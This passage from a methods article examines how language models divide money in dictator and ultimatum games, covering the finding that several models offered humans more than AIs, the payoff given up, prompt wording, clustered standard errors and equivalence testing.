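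Four models offered more to humans than to AIs. They may have expected people to reject low offers more often, or they may just be kinder to people. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same model for dictator offers to both a human and an AI. If DeepSeek also gave people about 27 points more as a dictator, kindness would be enough to explain the difference. If it gave both recipients the same amount, the threat of rejection would be the more likely explanation.

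Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a human accepts any offer of at least 25 percent, and that an AI responder has the same minimum as the model making the offer. A proposer facing a human can therefore keep at most 75 percent. A proposer who offers 50 percent gives up (75 − 50)/75, or 33 percent, of that possible payoff. If the offer is 24 percent, the human rejects it and the proposer gives up the entire payoff.

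When the models played for themselves against another AI, the forgone share ranged from about 8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 96 percent for Llama 3.3. Against a human, GPT-5 mini's share rose to about 60 percent. Llama gave away almost everything, while GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake with people and often offered too little to be safe from rejection.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly don't maximise their expected payoff. The data support this for Llama 3.3, because hardly any belief about responders would justify giving away more than 90 percent. The evidence is weaker for moderate offers, because the calculation assumes the proposer knows the exact minimum offer responders would accept, which it couldn't. A proposer might offer 40 percent to avoid rejection, and the calculation would count this as forgoing 20 percent of the possible payoff. The measure also can't separate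 fairness from habit, since a fair agent and one that always splits the money evenly out of habit both forgo 33 percent.

The models also had to explain each offer, and their explanations often mentioned the veto. Many described rejection as the main danger and recommended fairness to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to make a payment more likely. Other explanations followed the textbook reasoning, and some appealed to equality. Araujo and Uhlig found little sign that the models were copying published experiments, a possibility raised by Cook and colleagues' results.

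Some explanations described the game as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players worse off. Others recommended tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason doesn't prove that the offer came from coherent optimisation.

An experiment that uses only the ultimatum game can still test sensitivity to the veto well by stating the responder's minimum and varying it. If the offer rises with the minimum from 50 to 60 to 70 percent, and the model isn't merely copying numbers, the veto clearly affects its choice. But the experiment won't show what the model would give without a veto, because a selfish strategist and a fair agent would make the same offers at all three minimums.

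### Writing the prompts

The dictator and ultimatum prompts should differ only in the veto. The prompts Polachek and colleagues used also differed in their advice and opening lines. Even short prompts can differ by accident. Zhang and colleagues call the model "a decision maker" who will "decide" in the dictator game, but "a proposer" who will "propose" in the ultimatum game. The word "propose" suggests that somebody else has a say, even before the prompt mentions rejection.

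*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a safer method for a different game. It keeps the description of the game fixed and inserts the text for each condition in marked places. The dictator and ultimatum prompts could likewise differ only in one sentence, which would state whether the other player can reject the division and leave both with nothing.

However, "can't reject it" still mentions rejection, which could remind a model of the ultimatum game. A clean test of fairness needs a dictator prompt that says nothing about accepting or rejecting. It is probably best to run both dictator prompts, since comparing the offers would show how much mentioning rejection affects them.

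Researchers should also write many versions of the prompt and use each version in both games. They can then calculate one gap per version and treat the versions, not the individual answers, as the observations. Suppose 20 versions with 50 answers each produce 1,000 answers, and 90 percent of the variation lies between versions. A standard formula for grouped data gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

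1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 22

A margin of error based on 1,000 independent answers would be almost seven times too small. Araujo and Uhlig calculated their standard errors as if all answers were independent, and most of the standard errors for the average offers were below one percentage point.

It also helps to publish the full distribution of offers, as Wang and colleagues do in their charts. In the delta game, the standard deviation of the proself students' offers rose from 7 chips to 19 when the veto became weak. Some students must have cut their offers much more than others, which the fall in the average doesn't show.

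### When is a small gap evidence of no gap?

Finding no significant difference between the two offers doesn't show that they are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Van Dijk and colleagues' prosocial students offered 3.6 fewer chips when the veto was weak, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. But the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes imply a 90 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.0 chips, so the true drop could be almost nothing or as large as the whole gap between the two offers in some human groups.

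An equivalence test instead checks whether the gap is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, preferably before collecting data. Five percentage points would be reasonable here, since every human group in the earlier comparison had a larger average gap. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out both a gap above 5 points and a gap below −5. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −5 and 5.

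The next table applies the test to three imaginary experiments. In each, the standard deviation of the gap across prompt versions is 8 points.

| Prompt versions | Average gap | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | −6.6 to 8.6 | No | No |
| 20 | 1.0 | −2.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

The experiments with 5 and 20 versions have the same average gap, and it isn't significant in either, but only the one with 20 versions gives good evidence that the gap is small. With 200 versions, the researcher can be confident that the gap isn't zero but is smaller than in any of the human groups. A model that always offers half would also pass this test, so the researcher would still need to check what the tested model offers when the responder demands 60 percent.
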